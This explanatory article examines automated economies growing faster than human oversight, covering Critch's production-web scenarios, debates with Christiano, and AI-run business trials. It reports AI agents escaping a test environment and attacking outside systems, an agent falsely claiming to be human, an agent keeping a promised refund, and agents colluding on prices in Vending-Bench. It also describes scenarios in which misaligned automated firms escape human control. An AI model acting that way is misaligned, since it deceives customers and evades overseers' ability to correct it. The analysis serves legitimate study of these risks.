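# AI-run economies that grow faster than people can oversee them

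## What it means for an economy to outgrow human oversight

An economy outgrows human oversight when its firms expand and change faster than the people responsible for checking them can learn what has happened and respond. Oversight here means the ability of people outside a system to see what it does, judge it, and change or stop it in time. Writers on the subject mostly have in mind a possible future economy made up largely of automated firms, where artificial intelligence (AI) makes the day-to-day decisions and, if the firms are fully automated, machines also do the physical work.

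Suppose a group of such firms digs ore, smelts it, and builds robots and the factories that make more robots. The group owns 1,000 factories on 1 January and doubles in size every year, so three years later it owns 8,000. Oversight falls behind even if nobody hides anything or neglects a duty. The ministry that licenses the factories gets its figures six months late, so on 1 July of the first year an official sends out inspectors based on a list of 1,000 factories when there are already about 1,400. By July of the fourth year, the same delay leaves the list more than 3,000 factories short. The firms' directors meet once a quarter, and at each meeting the business is about a fifth larger than at the last. A court that takes two years to decide a lawsuit delivers its judgment to a company four times the size of the one the plaintiff sued.

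### Where the idea comes from

No such economy exists, and the idea in its present form is only about ten years old. *Ascended Economy?*, a 2016 Slate Star Codex post by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, describes how economic activity might drift away from human purposes through a series of sensible decisions. In his example, a company that makes batteries for electric cars replaces its inventor with an algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with business-running software. Then an algorithm-run fund buys its shares, and its customers become trucks that haul raw materials for similar companies. Each step makes business sense, but the company ends up growing without serving anyone.

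Alexander had doubts about his own story. He reasoned that the first companies must have sold something to people, so a closed loop of firms trading only with one another should form only by accident, and people should remain the ultimate shareholders. He also did not expect this future because he thought a superintelligent AI would emerge from a laboratory before anyone had time to build an economy around it.

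In 2021, the AI researcher Andrew Critch shifted the idea's emphasis from purpose to competition and speed. His *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes a "production web", a network of automated companies that trade with one another and need no outside input. In his scenario, boards, regulators and banks each fall behind it.

Neither man gave a growth rate, but several papers since 2025 have tried to. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note from Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gave that name to the very fast growth of physical production that would follow once robots and factories can build more robots and factories without human labour. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) discusses the same possibility as part of a broader argument that AI could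 compress a century of technological progress into a decade. Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) uses government accounts of American industry to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year, compared with every few decades today. The newest paper, *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), defines "breakaway" as the point at which the savings generated by machines and AI can pay for further automation without drawing on workers' savings.

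### Who watches an economy now

Several groups of people share the work of overseeing an economy, and the groups that see the most activity seldom have the most power to stop it.

Managers see their firm's work every day and can halt a production line or cancel a contract within the hour. The board of directors above them meets a handful of times a year and sees roughly what the managers choose to show it. It has large, blunt powers, such as dismissing the chief executive, refusing a big investment or selling the company. An outside auditor checks the firm's accounts against its records, usually once a year and by sampling. Auditors cannot stop anything themselves, but their refusal to sign off on the accounts alarms the firm's lenders.

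Investors and lenders work from those accounts and from prices. A price condenses a lot of information into one number, so a buyer can tell from a rise in the price of steel that steel is scarce, but not why. Investors can sell their shares, vote against directors or, most effectively, refuse to provide new money. Refusing works only while firms need outside money, so breakaway matters for oversight as well as for finance.

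Regulators see whatever the law entitles them to demand or inspect, and they can fine a firm, withdraw its licence or take a product off the market. They can also act quickly. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department forced the AI company Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models in June 2026 on national security grounds. The department had no law written for the purpose, so it used export controls. The government lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations, and it is hard to tell from outside what officials learned in that time.

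Judges can order almost anything, up to the break-up of a company, but they see only the disputes that somebody brings, and usually only after the harm is done. Only official statisticians look at the whole economy, but they have no power to stop any of it. Everyone else relies on their work, some of which is old. The most detailed American accounts of what each industry buys from every other, which Binder used in August 2026, describe 2017.

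Information therefore has to pass from person to person. A statistician or an auditor notices something, someone else reads about it, and a third person with the authority to act decides whether to. Each stage also depends on records people can read, such as invoices in ordinary money, minutes, and filings. The companies in Critch's scenario at one point switch to digital currencies among themselves because banks are too slow, which leaves auditors with very few records to check.

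### Doubling time and oversight lag

Two quantities describe how fast such an economy grows and how quickly people can respond to it. The doubling time, T, is how long a measure such as factory output takes to double. The oversight lag, L, is the time from an event in the economy until someone with the power to act knows of it and can respond. L includes the time people spend waiting for figures, reading them, arguing, deciding and giving an order.

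An economy that doubles every T years has gone through L/T doublings by the time the lag has passed. During the lag it therefore grows by a factor of

2^(L/T)

At steady growth of 2% a year, an ordinary rate for a rich country, the doubling time T is about 35 years. With a lag of six months, the exponent is 0.5/35, and the economy grows by about 1% before anyone can respond to its state at the start. If T is one year and the lag is still six months, the factor is the square root of two, which means growth of about 41%. The table repeats the calculation for other lags. Its middle column uses a doubling time of two years because Binder thinks an automated economy that did not burn fossil fuels would double closer to every two years than every one.

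| Oversight lag | T = 35 years | T = 2 years | T = 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.2% | 3% | 6% |
| Six months | 1% | 19% | 41% |
| Two years | 4% | 100% | 300% |

A month is quick for a public body. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the American approval of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine, which came during an emergency when everybody wanted speed. The key advisory meeting still took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the regulator must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue more generally that speeding up technology but not people has the same effect as slowing people down. They compare a tenfold acceleration to a century of ordinary progress in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

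Unseen growth depends only on the ratio of the lag L to the doubling time T, so to keep it constant, overseers would have to shorten the lag by the same factor as the doubling time shrinks. In an economy that doubles every year, they would have to cut a six-month lag to about five days to hold unseen growth at today's 1%.

The formula can mislead in both directions. It overstates the problem when growth is steady, because an official who knows that factories double every year can closely estimate this year's number from last year's count. But Forethought does not expect steady growth. It estimates that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubled, so T would shrink while the official was still using the old value. The formula can also understate the problem, because it measures only size. It leaves out new kinds of factories, new products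 and changes in ownership, which inspectors most need to know about and cannot extrapolate from past counts.

### Three claims that people run together

Discussions of this scenario often fail to distinguish three claims: that growth could be this fast, that oversight would then fail, and that the failure would amount to loss of control. Each has a different kind of support, and a person can accept one and reject the next without contradiction.

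The forecast that an economy could double every year depends on AI that can do the work people do, and Binder himself writes that current systems are not close to that. Forethought tentatively estimates that the number of robots could also double in about a year (the last doubling took six), but it calls its work a rough note and thanks Binder for suggesting one of its two methods, so the agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it seems. Most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points of growth at best, as Binder acknowledges in his longer series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*. The economists Jones and Tonetti explain the lower figure by what they call "weak links". Even when machines do most tasks, the tasks left to slowly improving human labour hold back total output. They label their own numbers very preliminary. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is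 Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, fairly observed that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

The failure of oversight can already be partly observed, without any explosion in output. National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* describes how more than 1,200 AI agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps on their own, broke out of a developer's test environment, coordinated on a makeshift message board and attacked outside systems. The developer did not notice until one of the targets began tracking the attack. The developer was OpenAI, whose technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11 to 13 July and says OpenAI traced it to its agents on 20 July. One of the organisations best equipped to watch such systems therefore took a week or so to trace the attack, which had ended by then.

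Anthropic's warning to investors is weaker evidence. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that the company, in the papers for its share offering in October 2026, wrote that AI might progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". Lawyers draft such passages to be complete, and the finance professor Jay Ritter notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies about to go public commonly list a sprawling set of risks. Both cases also come from AI laboratories, and how far they apply to steelworks and building sites is a matter of judgement.

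Overseers can also speed up. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, expects that auditors may increasingly need AI of their own if AI makes fraud subtler, faster and more frequent. That would shorten L, perhaps by a great deal, but people would then rely on one set of AI systems to monitor another. Cotra calls a world that depends on AI for protection from AI extremely precarious.

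Loss of control is, broadly, a state in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems, but authors disagree about the threshold, so whether failed oversight counts depends on the definition. The ministry with the outdated list of factories is badly informed, but it may still be able to cut off electricity to all of them at once. Some definitions would say it has already lost control, while others would say it is not close to doing so. A government could also be well informed but have little power to intervene. In one version of Critch's story, governments demand much more detailed reports from the automated companies and their banks, then find that they could not shut the companies down without a civil war.

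Firms that nobody supervises closely would not necessarily lead to catastrophe, either. *Looking back from 2041* is fiction, like Critch's story, but in this one the courts and competition authorities still work although people have left the firms. Regulators break up big automated companies more readily than they ever broke up human-run ones, because a break-up now sacrifices less efficiency. The automated firms do some damage and face large lawsuits, but on average they cause less harm of the kind people sue over than the human-run firms they replaced.

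## How competition could produce firms that run without people

Competition is the usual explanation of how people would disappear from firms, even if nobody wanted that result. A manager sees rivals win business by letting software approve their orders, and does the same. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* gives the most detailed account. In it, Critch tells the story of the production web four times with different details, because he thinks the details make little difference to the ending.

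### The production web, step by step

In the basic version (Critch's 1a), researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and several software companies turn it into "management assistants". An assistant reads a company's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that it can direct their staff without them and settle some quarrels. Companies in nearly every industry replace managers with it, sometimes including the chief executive, and companies that hold back fall behind.

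The automated companies then begin to favour one another as trading partners, because they answer faster, handle more deals at once and negotiate more inventively. The early members of this network work in materials, real estate, construction and utilities. "Precision manufacturing" companies join them, with robots that can build almost anything given materials, a site, some 3D printers and electricity. Together these industries supply most of what a new factory needs, so the network can run without input from outside companies. One member adapts the assistant to do software engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years software and robots have replaced all the workers at most of these companies, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages.

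So far people have benefited, because goods are plentiful and cheap. Critch loosely describes the companies' aim as maximising production, but their real objectives are encoded in large networks of parameters that developers tuned during the early boom and nobody can read. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies serve humanity or merely appease it. Regulators have no paper trail to follow, because the companies have stopped using banks. Antitrust lawsuits fail because courts judge them largely by whether consumers are worse off, and consumers are getting low prices.

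By the time people agree that the companies' aims conflict with their own, the factories are well defended and everyone depends on them for basic needs, so the companies no longer have to please anybody. They use up farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen, and humanity dies out.

Ordinary commercial motives can explain the early steps but not the later ones. A firm can replace its managers with software and still pay dividends to its shareholders, who want to survive. Critch therefore needs another reason why the companies would stop working for their owners, and most of the debate that followed his post was about that reason.

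### What Critch changes and what he keeps

| Version | What companies automate first | What banks and governments do |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Management | Companies abandon banks, and auditors lose the records |
| 1b | Software engineering | The same as in 1a |
| 1c | Management | Some banks automate, and governments demand detailed reports |
| 1d | Deal-making | Officials worry, but act too slowly |

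In 1b, the software writes code, so engineers lose their jobs before managers do. Companies use the coding assistant to build negotiating software, and later one company builds management software that decides what to make next and instructs the coding assistants. The same network forms, though jobs disappear in a different order.

Version 1c gives more reason to doubt that better information would solve the problem. Some banks automate to keep up with the flow of transactions, and the production web becomes their customer. Governments require the companies and their banks to report what they spend, how the spending relates to their objectives, and how those objectives will benefit society. But some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom, so the stricter countries follow or lose importance. Some citizens then ask for a shutdown, but that would mean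 the civil war mentioned earlier, fought partly against people who depend on the companies to survive.

Version 1d runs much faster. It starts with decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which run on software rules and need no managers. A fictional company releases free bargaining software to promote its digital currency, and developers use the software to build DAOs that arrange deals and take a cut. Dozens exist by day 60. By day 150 they have arrangements with almost every major company, and within six months they start building mines and factories. They also give away houses, 100,000 a day by the end of the first year, which keeps the public on their side. In the second year, three of the DAOs build factories that make more factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more a day.

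At that rate the number of factories would double roughly every nine hours, nearly a thousand times faster than the doubling time of about a year that Binder estimates for a fully automated economy. Critch gives no engineering analysis to support the figure and takes no position on how fast such a scenario could really unfold.

### An outcome that does not depend on who acts

Critch calls the pattern behind these stories a robust agent-agnostic process. "Robust" means that the process recovers from disturbances, and "agent-agnostic" means that it reaches the same result whichever person, company or machine takes each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker wanders off, the others keep going and the stray hurries to rejoin them. The people in front choose the route, but the group would still arrive if someone else led.

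He suggests that a robust process usually has a control loop, meaning a mechanism that pushes a system back on course, as a thermostat does. In the production web, the loop is competitive pressure, which rewards faster ways of producing and eliminates slower ones, including those that rely on people. If the banks fail to keep up, companies go around them, and if the banks automate, companies use them, so people stop handling the money in either case.

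Critch therefore concludes that repairing one firm or one AI system would not be enough. Suppose a single steelmaker installs a trustworthy AI manager that waits for human approval. Its customers can go to a competitor that does not wait, and the trustworthy firm shrinks until it hardly affects the outcome. Critch adds that persuading a whole group to change course is sometimes easier than persuading one member. For example, it may be easier to change a group's dinner plans than to stop one friend from joining the rest.

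He sees two ways to intervene. One is to ensure that all AI systems and companies have strong preferences against pushing people aside. The other is to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level and give companies more cooperative ways of dealing with one another. He considers both valuable and arguably necessary, though he admits that people still have to work out what level is tolerable in each industry. He does not think all such processes are bad, and he endorses a proposal by the scholars Clark and Hadfield to use market-like competition to find regulatory solutions to AI risks.

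However, Critch's four stories can't show that the process is robust in the real world. He varies the order of automation, the behaviour of the banks and the speed, but keeps competition strong every time. The stories illustrate what strong competition might do and leave open what happens when it is weaker.

### Two other versions of the mechanism

Alexander's essay at Slate Star Codex, which Critch cites, goes further into ownership. Alexander expected investment to be automated along with labour and management. Hedge fund managers grow rich by taking part of their clients' money, so a fund without managers would have an advantage even if it picked shares no better. The result would be "robot companies with robot workers owned by robot capitalists".

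Alexander also gave a minimal example of an economy without customers. One company uses steel to make mining robots, and the other uses mining robots to produce steel. Each sells for money, or for the other's product at a low enough price. The pair could keep trading and expanding whether or not anyone else wanted steel or robots. Alexander did not know whether a whole economy could form such a loop. He also considered drift as one of the accidents that might cut people out. If a hundred layers of companies separate a mine from the nearest human customer, and each layer serves the one below it slightly wrongly, the work of the hundredth could have little to do with what people want.

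The economist Robert Murphy replied within weeks, in *Mises Defeats the Robot Overlords* (2016), that the loop works only if nobody owns the iron ore or one of the two companies does. If people own the ore, the robots cannot multiply without their approval. Murphy is right that somebody has to sell the ore, and the objection applies to Critch's web as well. But an owner may approve every sale because every sale is profitable, and a mining company with automated management may leave the decision to software. Owners can refuse to sell, but competition determines how much money they lose by refusing.

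*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes a scenario that shows how this could look from inside a firm. An automated steelmaker asks hundreds of suppliers for iron ore. Most have sales staff who need hours or days to check stock and prepare a quote, while a few have software that answers in seconds. Delays cost money, so within months the steelmaker buys only from the automated suppliers. At a manufacturing company, managers try to review what the purchasing system does, but it places hundreds more orders while they are reading the first batch, so the company automates the managers' work too. A chief executive who insists on human approval needs hours to close deals that her competitors close in minutes, and her shareholders revolt.

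Grey and Segerie acknowledge that they adapted the story from Critch's, so its agreement with his adds no independent support. But it shows clearly where the commercial advantage comes from, which makes it easier to see where the advantage would be small. A quote that arrives in seconds is worth a great deal to a share trader but much less to a steelmaker whose ore then spends three weeks at sea.

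A later reviewer who praised Critch's post highly made a similar complaint, that Critch assumes a large part of the economy can always make the most efficient change, and does. The reviewer pointed out that big companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may object to dealing with machines, but thought more work on the scenarios could answer most of these points.

### Would the firms still serve their owners?

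The strongest critics of Critch's stories accepted the competition in them but questioned the ending. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, commented that the management software is plainly not aligned with its owners, meaning that it does not do what they want, so the stories describe a familiar problem with individual AI systems. Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on aligning language models, asked why a company aligned with its shareholders would maximise production at all. His own *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, posted a week after Critch's, resembles it in many ways, but is his attempt to picture what happens if alignment turns out to be hard.

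Even if the firms are aligned, owners who reinvest nearly everything will gradually gain share of the economy from owners who spend part of their income on human welfare. Christiano argued that this happens "very, very slowly". He wrote that if the average savings rate is 99% and his own is 95%, his share of the world will fall by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold.

The loss is smaller than that if wealth grows in proportion to saving. Assume that everybody earns the same return and lives on it. An owner who saves a fraction s of that income, in an economy where the average owner saves S, sees their share multiplied by

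G^(s/S − 1)

by the time the economy has grown by a factor of G. With s = 0.95, S = 0.99 and G = 10,000, the exponent is about −0.04 and the result is 0.69. The owner keeps 69% of their original share, and since the whole economy is 10,000 times larger, they are about 6,900 times richer. Christiano may have had a different calculation in mind. If owners put aside 95% or 99% of everything they hold once in each doubling, the result is 0.58, which is closer to his half. Either figure supports his point.

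Other savings rates give very different results.

| Owner's savings rate | Share kept after 10,000-fold growth | Growth in the owner's wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100% | 10,000 times |
| 95% | 69% | 6,900 times |
| 90% | 43% | 4,300 times |
| 50% | 1% | 100 times |
| 25% | 0.1% | 10 times |

Christiano put the current global savings rate at about 25%. Owners who kept saving at that rate would end up ten times richer but own only a tiny share of total wealth. That may be fine for their standard of living, but votes at shareholder meetings and influence over governments depend more on the share. His argument therefore needs owners who care about the future to save most of what they earn. He thought they could, because keeping people safe and comfortable costs very little compared with the output of such an economy. A group could pay for rapidly rising living standards with a small part of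 its initial wealth and invest the rest. He added that taxes already move far more wealth from high savers to low savers than these differences in saving would, and that wars redistribute wealth even faster.

"Slowly" is also relative to growth rather than calendar time. An economy grows 10,000-fold in just over 13 doublings. That takes more than four and a half centuries at today's ordinary growth of 2% a year, but it would take about 13 years at Binder's pace, which is not long for a parliament to notice a shift in ownership and respond.

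### Critch's reply

Critch accepted that supporting people would cost very little in the long run, but he expected owners who ignored human values to pull ahead quickly in the early years. He asked readers to imagine two rival cultures, A and B, that both want to preserve human values. Within A, a group emerges that favours efficient business above everything else. The change is too subtle to alarm the leaders of either side, but the group's automated companies make A more productive through small advantages that add up until A threatens B. By then A's leaders cannot suppress the group, and B allows a similar one to grow.

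Christiano replied that this explained what happens once the efficient group is ahead but not how it got there, and that people who care about human welfare can invest too. Critch answered that the easiest way for them to gain influence would often be to buy into the ruthless companies or copy them. He also expected the parts of each culture that maximise production to cooperate well with one another. Christiano saw no reason for widget makers in America and China to cooperate more readily than anyone else, because an American firm that gave its methods to Chinese competitors would lose ground to one that sold them. Critch said two monopolies with good negotiating software might agree to charge each other less if both gained, which ordinary firms already do when it pays. They did not settle the matter, and Critch said he would try to clear up the confusions in a new post.

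Critch's better answer is about boards and does not depend on savings. Commenters had asked why an aligned AI chief executive would not explain to the board what was going wrong. Critch replied that at first it would, and the directors would correct its course in regular meetings. Then they would see that the meetings slowed the company, and would tell the AI to act without them. The AI might warn that it would follow their wishes less closely, and they would answer, "Do it anyway; done is better than perfect". Every board would want the others to stop, but no board could stop alone, and antitrust law makes it awkward for competitors to agree on a slower pace.

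Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree, and he thinks it dangerous to treat a nearly aligned AI as fully aligned. An AI with a 99.99% chance of making each decision correctly would be almost certain to make a mistake in a million decisions. Only a few of those mistakes might matter, but without the meetings, directors would no longer have the chance to catch them there.

Christiano's formula can also be used here, with growth rates in place of savings rates. If board meetings lowered a firm's growth rate by a twentieth, the firm would keep 63% of its share of the economy as the economy grew 10,000-fold. A firm that grew only half as fast as the others because it waited for people to check its work would keep 1%. The competitive pressure to remove people therefore depends on how much human checking slows growth, which neither man estimated.

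Another reader asked why the aligned AI executives would not negotiate a slower pace among themselves. Critch answered that being good at following a board's wishes does not make an AI good at reaching agreements with other companies, so he wanted researchers to work on bargaining. He granted that cheaper and better alignment would make boards less tempted to give up their checks. When Christiano said that companies with opaque objectives sounded misaligned, Critch replied that he would have written "imperfectly aligned" but was happy to accept "misaligned."

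### Which premises carry the argument

That concession matters because the stories end as they do only if competition is strong and the firms are misaligned. Competition alone could take people out of everyday decisions wherever waiting for them would lose a firm a lot of business. But if the AI systems did what the owners wanted without supervision, the owners would lose little by leaving them to it, and they could still stop the machines from using up the farmland. Misalignment alone would also be dangerous, since an AI could do serious harm between board meetings, but the directors would have no commercial reason to stop meeting. In Critch's account, competition gives them that reason, so a small fault in each company's AI goes uncorrected.

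Competition causes most of the loss of oversight. A board that has told its AI to stop checking in has stopped overseeing it, whether or not the AI is making mistakes. Directors would learn of a mistake later, perhaps from a customer or a court.

The strength of the pressure depends partly on law. Grey and Segerie argue that drug companies, which compete fiercely and lose money with every month of delay, rarely cut corners on safety because regulators will not approve an untested drug, patients can sue, and doctors prefer medicines with a good record. Every seller has to pay for testing, so a careful company is not at a disadvantage. A rule requiring human approval of large automated contracts could work the same way within one country, provided that companies could not escape it by moving abroad, as they do in both Critch's story and Grey and Segerie's.

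## What AI-run businesses can do so far

Critch's argument depends on software being able to manage a company at least as well as people do. The main public tests of this are small: a few office vending machines, a gift shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. Andon Labs, a startup with about ten employees, took part in all of them. It puts AI agents in charge of real businesses to learn where the agents fail. Ynet's *הסיוט הגדול הגיע* reports that the company has lost tens of thousands of dollars keeping the shop and the café open. Owners who needed the income would probably have closed both.

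### Vending machines

In the first phase of Project Vend in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a version of Anthropic's AI model Claude, named Claudius, manage a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco lunchroom. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes its instructions, which told it to make a profit on popular products and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius lost money, and according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), staff persuaded it to sell tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. It also once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer, according to the same report.

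For the second phase, Anthropic switched to newer models and gave Claudius better tools, including a record of what it had paid for each item. By December 2025 the business had four machines in three cities, and Anthropic reported that loss-making weeks had largely disappeared. One of the most useful changes was telling Claudius to research prices and delivery times before it answered a customer, which made its quotes higher and slower but more realistic. It also helped that employees had grown tired of asking it for discounts.

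Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI chief executive named Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved about eight requests for leniency for every one it refused, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. In one message it set a revenue target of $15,000, counted $2,649.20 so far, and gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25, which is about $64 too low. Anthropic suspects that the business made money in spite of Cash. Both agents ran on the same underlying model, so Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots. Using AI systems to oversee other AI systems would raise the same problem with higher stakes.

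People had to step in several times. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract that fixed the price of onions months ahead, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Claudius tried to hire a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. After a muddled vote about the chief executive's name, it announced that an employee had become chief executive, and the project's overseers had to take back control. Claudius also couldn't pay for anything by itself, because Anthropic wanted a person to check every purchase.

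The *Wall Street Journal*'s reporters were tougher customers. According to Futurism, the agents in their newsroom started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke. Anthropic suspects that many of these failures come from training models to be helpful, which made them run a business the way a friend would.

### A shop and a café

Andon Market, a store that opened in San Francisco in April 2026, is a harder test because it has to pay rent and wages. Andon Labs' founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that the founders gave an agent named Luna $100,000 and a debit card and told it to make a profit. Luna initially ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

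Luna handled the setup well. Vedomosti's *ИИ научился увольнять* (2026) reports that it took five minutes to create profiles on job sites and post an advertisement, then interviewed about 20 of the roughly 100 applicants. It also found painters online, briefed them by phone and paid them, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*.

The shop has lost money ever since. It was down about $13,000 soon after opening, and after four months Entrepreneur reported a loss of $62,000. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quoted a reporter from the news site SFGate who found that the balance had fallen to $60,000, a loss of only $40,000. Perhaps somebody turned "down to $62,000" into "down $62,000", in which case the two reports agree. The reporter also found that revenue was far below the cost of running the AI.

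Luna worked out that the shop needed to earn about $500 a day to break even, which looks optimistic. Rent is about $250 a day. Clerks earn at least $22 an hour, according to Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), so one clerk working eight hours costs at least $176. That leaves at most about $74 a day to pay for the stock, the electricity and the AI.

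Luna was a lenient but forgetful manager. It approved every request for time off, including last-minute ones that left nobody to open the shop, and it posted one employee's salary in a channel that other staff could read. It also ordered a large number of candles. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) adds that Luna made false statements about the shop and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan, but an AI system wrote that summary, so it is weak evidence. Felix Carson, a clerk, called Luna a "decent manager" but said the job felt "like I'm running the store, and then there's an AI that has a checklist".

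The Stockholm café opened the same month, run by an agent named Mona on Google's Gemini model with a budget of $21,000. Mona arranged electricity and internet, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers, according to an Associated Press report cited in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026). But it ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, and on some days it forgot to order bread. Andon Labs blamed the model's limited memory. Once a past order dropped out of the text the model could take in at one time, Mona no longer had access to it.

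By mid-May the café had sold $5,700 worth of goods and spent more than $16,000. Ynet reports about $9,000 in sales and $38,000 in spending for the whole time Mona ran on Gemini. If both reports counted sales the same way, well over half of that revenue came in the first four weeks, when the café was a novelty. Andon Labs then moved Mona to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which cut the wasteful orders.

That did not bring in customers. In November, Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that the café made fewer than 10 sales on most days, and that on many of those days the AI cost at least as much as the café took in. A human manager's salary would also use up the revenue of such a quiet café, so the result reflects low demand more than the price of AI.

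### What people still did

Petersson describes his businesses as having no human "decision-makers", according to Fortune (2026), but people took part in the first dismissal at Andon Market, in August 2026. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna, the AI manager, had forgotten the policy it wrote, and somebody had to remind it. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people reviewed and carried out the decision, according to Pandey (2026) in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*.

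| Task at Andon Market | Luna's part | People's part |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the shop | Chose the stock, found contractors | Signed the lease, supplied the money, helped with permits |
| Hiring | Advertised and interviewed | Andon Labs became the legal employer |
| Daily running | Ordered goods, set prices and shifts | Unlocked the door, filled shelves, watched for thieves |
| Dismissal | Recommended it | Prompted, reviewed and carried it out |

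Some of this work exists because of the law. In Sweden, many companies ask customers to identify themselves with BankID, a digital identity that only a person can have. Vedomosti reports that Mona signed a three-year, fixed-price electricity contract with Vattenfall, which did not require BankID, instead of looking for the cheapest contract. Legislators could remove this obstacle even though better models would not. Delaware, for instance, has a draft law for companies managed by AI.

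Staff did all the physical work and also corrected the AI's mistakes. Both businesses would have done worse with robots that followed the AI's instructions exactly. Carson sometimes ignored Luna's instruction to check something in the back room because he did not want to leave the shop floor empty. Luna also repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to remove it. In Stockholm, baristas bought pastries at a supermarket when Mona missed the bakery's deadline.

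### Simulated businesses

Simulations remove the physical work and the legal obstacles, so they test business judgement more directly. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, an AI agent runs an imaginary vending machine business for a simulated year. It orders stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers (some of them dishonest) and deals with late deliveries and refund requests. The score is the money the agent has at the end, averaged over five runs. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000.

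The AI models have earned far less than that. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* gives $3,591 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 and $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6. The best of these results is about an eighth of the human estimate. Newer models do not always do better. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, from June 2026, reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 did worse than the older Opus 4.7, which then held the record. The ratio is rough because the benchmark's makers estimated the human figure themselves, but only a very large error would close the gap.

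The simulated agents failed in the opposite way to Claudius. Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund for an expired chocolate bar, then kept the money because "every dollar matters". In a version of the test where several agents compete, it agreed with a rival to fix the price of bottled water. In five later runs, only Fable 5 proposed such deals, reasoning that this was "technically collusion, which is risky, but the payoff could be significant". Opus 4.8 accepted offers to collude, while GPT-5.5 never did.

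Those results bear on the dispute between Critch and Christiano about whether automated firms would cooperate at people's expense. Some models will collude to sell bottled water, but others in the same market refuse. Whether companies collude may therefore depend partly on whose model they buy.

### The distance to an automated firm

Andon Market is one of the closest public cases to a fully automated firm, but it falls well short. Luna makes many of the decisions, although staff overrule or ignore some of them, and people do all the physical work. The shop also depends on its founders' money. To expand itself, an automated sector would have to earn enough to pay for its growth, whereas Andon Market's balance fell by about $8,000 a month in its first five months. Under the kind of competition Critch describes, any retailer that copied it today would lose out to its rivals.

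The experiments make AI look worse than it would in ordinary business, because Andon Labs deliberately gives it the whole job. A shopkeeper who wanted to make money would let software write the advertisements and supplier emails, but have a person check whether the shop needed more candles. Petersson, who co-founded Andon Labs, told the *New York Times* that the trial proves businesses shouldn't give AI full control.

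AI-run businesses have improved at very different speeds. Vending machines went from regular losses to mostly profitable weeks in about half a year, helped by better tools and by people who stepped in when things went wrong. The shop and the café, which had to pay rent and attract strangers, showed no comparable improvement between April and the autumn.

More varied trials began in September 2026, when Andon Labs opened Pion, the platform behind its own businesses, to outside users as a research preview with a waiting list. In *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес*, Darth Sahara (2026) explains that a person sets the strategy and a lead agent divides the work among other models that can use email, the phone, a browser and bank accounts. The businesses on Pion were still losing money at launch. But users can choose the kind of business, and one that sells software or advice online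 would avoid most of the physical work that Luna and Mona had to leave to their staff.

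## Delaware's draft law for companies managed by AI

At Andon Market, Luna could choose the stock and interview clerks, but people had to sign the lease and become the legal employer. A draft law in Delaware would create an "Artificial Intelligence Company", or AIC, which could sign leases and employ people at the direction of an AI agent. Nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered in Delaware, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500 (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*), so a new kind of company there could spread widely.

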